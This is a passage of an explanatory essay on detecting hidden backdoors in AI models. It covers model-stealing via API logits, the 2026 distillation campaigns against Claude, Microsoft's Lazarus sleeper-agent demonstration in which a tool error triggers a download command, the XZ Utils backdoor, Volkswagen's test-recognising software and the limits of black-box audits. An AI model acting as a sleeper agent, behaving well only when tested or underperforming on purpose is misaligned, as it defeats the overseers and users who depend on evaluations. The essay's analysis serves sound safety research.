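The matrix $W$ has about 50,000 rows, one for each token, but only $d$ columns, so the scores can't all vary independently. In a toy model with three tokens and $d=2$, the third score might always be the sum of the first two. Someone who collects the scores for more than $d$ different prompts can calculate how many scores vary independently, which is $d$. They can also recover $W$ from the same data, except for an unknown mixing of the internal numbers that doesn't affect the scores.

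The interface returned probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but it let users raise or lower the score of any token they named. The researchers combined these two features to work out the scores it didn't return.

"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" (2024) reports that the hidden dimension $d$ was 1,024 for OpenAI's Ada and 2,048 for Babbage, and OpenAI confirmed both figures. Ada's last layer contains about 51 million numbers, roughly 500 times as many as the whole network that Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov recovered in 2020. Ada's layer was easier to recover because it only multiplies and adds, with no neurons that switch on and off. The researchers also estimated that recovering the last layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than \$2,000. They warned the companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

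A copier who recovers this layer learns almost nothing about a trigger. $W$ is the same for every prompt, and the trigger changes $h$ in the earlier layers, before the model applies $W$.

### Reported distillation campaigns

Most copiers want a model's abilities and don't need its weights. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese AI companies sent its model Claude more than 16 million queries through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI accused one of them, DeepSeek, of similar conduct in a memo to a US congressional committee the same month.

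Each prompt could look harmless on its own, but Anthropic says it recognized the copying because variations of one prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. It linked the accounts to particular companies through network addresses and other records. It detected MiniMax's copying while MiniMax was still collecting data. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

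Later accusations involved larger figures. In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses, according to Ofonagoro's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026). In September, it accused seven laboratories of distilling Claude. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of a news report, attributes 151 million exchanges to one Alibaba operation.

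| Reported in 2026 | Accused | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 |
| February | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million |
| February | MiniMax | Over 13 million |
| June | Operators linked to Alibaba | 28 million |
| September | Alibaba, one operation | 151 million |

(The two Alibaba figures may overlap.)

In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Chen and Zhang (2026) quote Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who says that the accusation is meant to hold back China's progress and that the whole industry uses distillation. Anthropic also calls distillation widespread and legitimate, but it objects that the companies it accused broke its terms of service and used false accounts. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times when the article was published.

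Outsiders can't check the counts or the attributions, because Anthropic's February post describes the kinds of evidence it used but doesn't include the records. Anthropic also has an interest in the accusations, since it uses them to argue for export controls on chips. The US government has since made its own accusations. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* covers these and a National Security Agency advisory of September 8, but adds that the disclosures don't show how much distillation matters to Chinese AI as a whole.

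### What the copiers could not have collected

Claude's interface has not offered logits, so the accused companies presumably trained on text alone. When Mansurov and others trained a student on 3,000 texts, it picked up almost nothing of its teacher's backdoor. A student trained by Dubiński and others did acquire a backdoor after about 3.4 million texts, far fewer than the larger campaigns collected. However, that student had the same base model as its teacher, whereas a competitor's model has a different base from Claude's.

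The copiers might also have come across a trigger by chance. If the 151 million prompts had been random, then by the $3/N$ rule they would very probably have included any trigger that occurs in more than one prompt in 50 million. But the February campaigns concentrated on such things as coding, reasoning and the use of software tools, and many of the prompts were nearly identical. If a trigger never occurs in such prompts, the behavior it causes would be missing from the answers, however many the copiers collected.

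Some of the later data were more varied. According to ClawBeat, the laboratories also gave Claude their own users' conversations and bought transcripts from resellers. If someone who knew a trigger had used it in one of those transcripts, the laboratory would have an example of the hidden behaviour, probably without noticing it.

The copiers also wanted Claude's reasoning. DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. This text can be useful training material, but it is written to fit the answer and may not match the calculation that produced the answer. If a trigger had caused the answer, the written reasoning might not mention the trigger.

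Anthropic warns in a post that illicit copies of a model are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is plausible, because a copier who asks mainly about programming will see few refusals of dangerous requests. But the post gives no test results for any copy, and a copier can add its own safety training.

### Triggers in language models: demonstrations and incidents

In November 2026 Microsoft published two reports on backdoors in AI agents, which are models that can run commands and use other software. *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (Microsoft, 2026) covers Lazarus, the method from *Lazare, veni foras* that turns a capable agent into a sleeper agent by editing fewer than ten neurons. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (files that store a model's weights) can lead coding agents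 to run malicious code.

Lazarus is a demonstration, and Microsoft has seen no attacker use it, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026). In one trial, an altered model was repairing a web server and worked normally for three turns. Then the server returned a connection error, and the model issued a command to download and run a program, which it did inside a sealed test environment. So the trigger can arrive in a tool's output without the user typing it.

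The researchers measured success with a harmless command that prints a marker. On an 8-billion-parameter model, the command appeared in at least 98.8% of triggered sessions and in none of the clean sessions they checked. On two larger models, the success rate ranged from 51% to 99.5%, depending on the setup. In one setup on the smaller of those two, the command also appeared in 0.14% of clean sessions. A tester would need to run about 500 clean sessions in that setup to have an even chance of seeing it.

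Ordinary tests gave little sign of the backdoor. On Terminal-Bench, which tests agents' practical skills, the Qwen models' pass rate fell from 46.59% to 42.05% after they were backdoored. A buyer who had never seen the original score would have no reason to be suspicious. The Hacker News points out that the reported attack rates measure how often the model writes the command, not how often a full attack would succeed.

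Backdoors are easier to detect with access to the model's weights. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that advanced AI agents could spot the edits when researchers asked them to examine the weights, but that reliable detection requires the original weights for comparison. Microsoft advises companies to limit what an agent can do, for example by having a person approve risky commands. These limits reduce the damage from a backdoor even if it goes undetected.

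Real incidents with published models have involved malware, which is simpler than a hidden trigger. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning* cites a case from May 2026 in which the security company HiddenLayer found malware in the top trending repository on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The repository contained a program that launched data-stealing software. The model itself had learned nothing harmful, so ordinary security tools could look for the malware.

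DeepSeek-R1, a widely used Chinese model, has shown behavior closer to a trigger. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that the model wrote code with severe vulnerabilities in 19% of cases when the prompt contained no politically sensitive terms, and in 27.2% when the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that anyone had trained the model to do this, and suggested that it was a side effect of training to follow Chinese political rules.

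This effect resembles the accidental triggers that Clarke and others found in the laboratory. A tester would first have to think of mentioning Tibet, and the effect is so weak that detecting it reliably would then take about 410 programs of each kind.

The absence of a confirmed malicious trigger is only weak evidence that none exists. If someone planted an exact trigger and rarely used it, users would have little to notice. Researchers have also shown that their scanners mainly detect triggers that are fixed phrases.

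### XZ Utils: a backdoor that checked signatures

XZ Utils is a free set of data-compression tools included in most Linux systems. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years earning the project maintainer's trust, and in early 2024 released two versions containing a backdoor. On some systems, the remote login program loads the XZ compression library, so the backdoor could intercept login attempts.

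The backdoor in the library worked much like the signature backdoor by Goldwasser and others. The library contained a verification key, and the server ran a hidden command only if a login attempt carried that command with a valid signature. Any other attempt got the normal response. The signature also depended on the server's identity, so someone who recorded a triggered login couldn't reuse it on a different server. Researchers who took the code apart could read the verification key, but they couldn't trigger the backdoor until they replaced the key with one of their own.

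Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor in March 2024 while measuring the speed of other software. He noticed that failed logins on his machine used a surprising amount of processor time. One attempt took about 0.8 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds before the update. He also remembered odd error messages that a memory-checking tool had produced a few weeks earlier. He traced the problem to the compression library and published his findings on March 29, before the infected versions had reached most stable releases of Linux.

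The server had correctly rejected all of those logins, and Freund could have sent a million more without getting a wrong response. The backdoor's author had kept it from showing in the server's responses but not in their timing, and Freund could investigate the delay because he had the code.

Response times would probably not expose a backdoor like Lazarus. The altered model performs the same number of multiplications as the original, only with different numbers, so it should take just as long to answer.

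### Volkswagen: software that recognised the test

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test. The software used signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. The pollution controls worked fully only during a test, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

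Under the two-case rule, the trigger was the test itself, and it switched on the *good* behaviour. Regulators could have repeated the test a thousand times on the same car, and it would have passed every time. The models in *Sleeper Agents* simulate the same problem.

Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by testing diesel cars on real roads with portable equipment. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, had commissioned the tests. In results published in 2014, a Volkswagen Jetta exceeded the emissions limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and a Passat by a factor of 5 to 20, although both cars had passed the standard laboratory test. Regulators then questioned Volkswagen for more than a year before it admitted what the software did.

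The road tests also measured only outputs, yet they revealed the hidden behaviour. This worked because the behaviour was common in ordinary driving, whereas ordinary applicants don't use the loan classifier's secret code.

With access to the software, researchers later learned how the deception worked and how widespread it was. Contag and others analysed about 900 copies of engine software in *How They Did It* (2017) and found a possible cheating mechanism in more than 400. Volkswagen's version compared the distance the car had driven over time with the pattern of known official tests. The researchers could search the copies automatically, without driving a car, but they already knew what kind of behaviour to look for.

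### What outside evaluators get to see

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that outside evaluators need more than the ability to query a model. An evaluator with the weights can search more efficiently for inputs that cause bad behaviour, study the model's internal calculations, and retrain it to see whether a suppressed ability returns. They also call for information about the model's development, such as its training data and the results of internal tests. For example, an evaluator who knows that a developer used text from a particular source can check that source for poisoned documents instead of guessing at triggers.

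Detection experiments support much of this argument, since most of the detectors that worked on language models needed the weights or activations. But white-box access doesn't guarantee success, as the cryptographic proofs and the unsolved Jane Street models show. Casper and colleagues claim only that it allows much closer scrutiny, and they ask auditors to state what access they had so that readers can judge the results.

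Developers have reasons to refuse auditors access to a model's weights. A leaked copy can't be recalled, and the weights and training data are trade secrets. Even access to logits carries a risk, since the attack on OpenAI's last layer depended on reported probabilities. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could work at the developer's premises, or send their analyses to the developer's computers and receive only the results. Either arrangement would let auditors use activations without taking a copy of the weights.

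Defences against copying can also make independent research harder. In response to the distillation campaigns, Anthropic tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, because copiers had often exploited such accounts. It also looks for large numbers of similar prompts. A researcher searching for a trigger may have to send many similar prompts too, as Hughes and others did in their token look-up.

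Most outside evaluators have only black-box access, but some get more. When the evaluator METR examined OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it could read the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI answered a list of questions about the model. Such access helps an evaluator judge whether a model is deliberately underperforming on a test. It is less useful for finding a trigger, because a backdoored model's reasoning can be entirely normal on prompts that lack the trigger.

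An outside evaluator who works through an interface can't compare the weights in use with the original ones, as Microsoft recommends. For a closed model, only the developer can do that. The evaluator can't even confirm that the model they tested is the one the public later uses.
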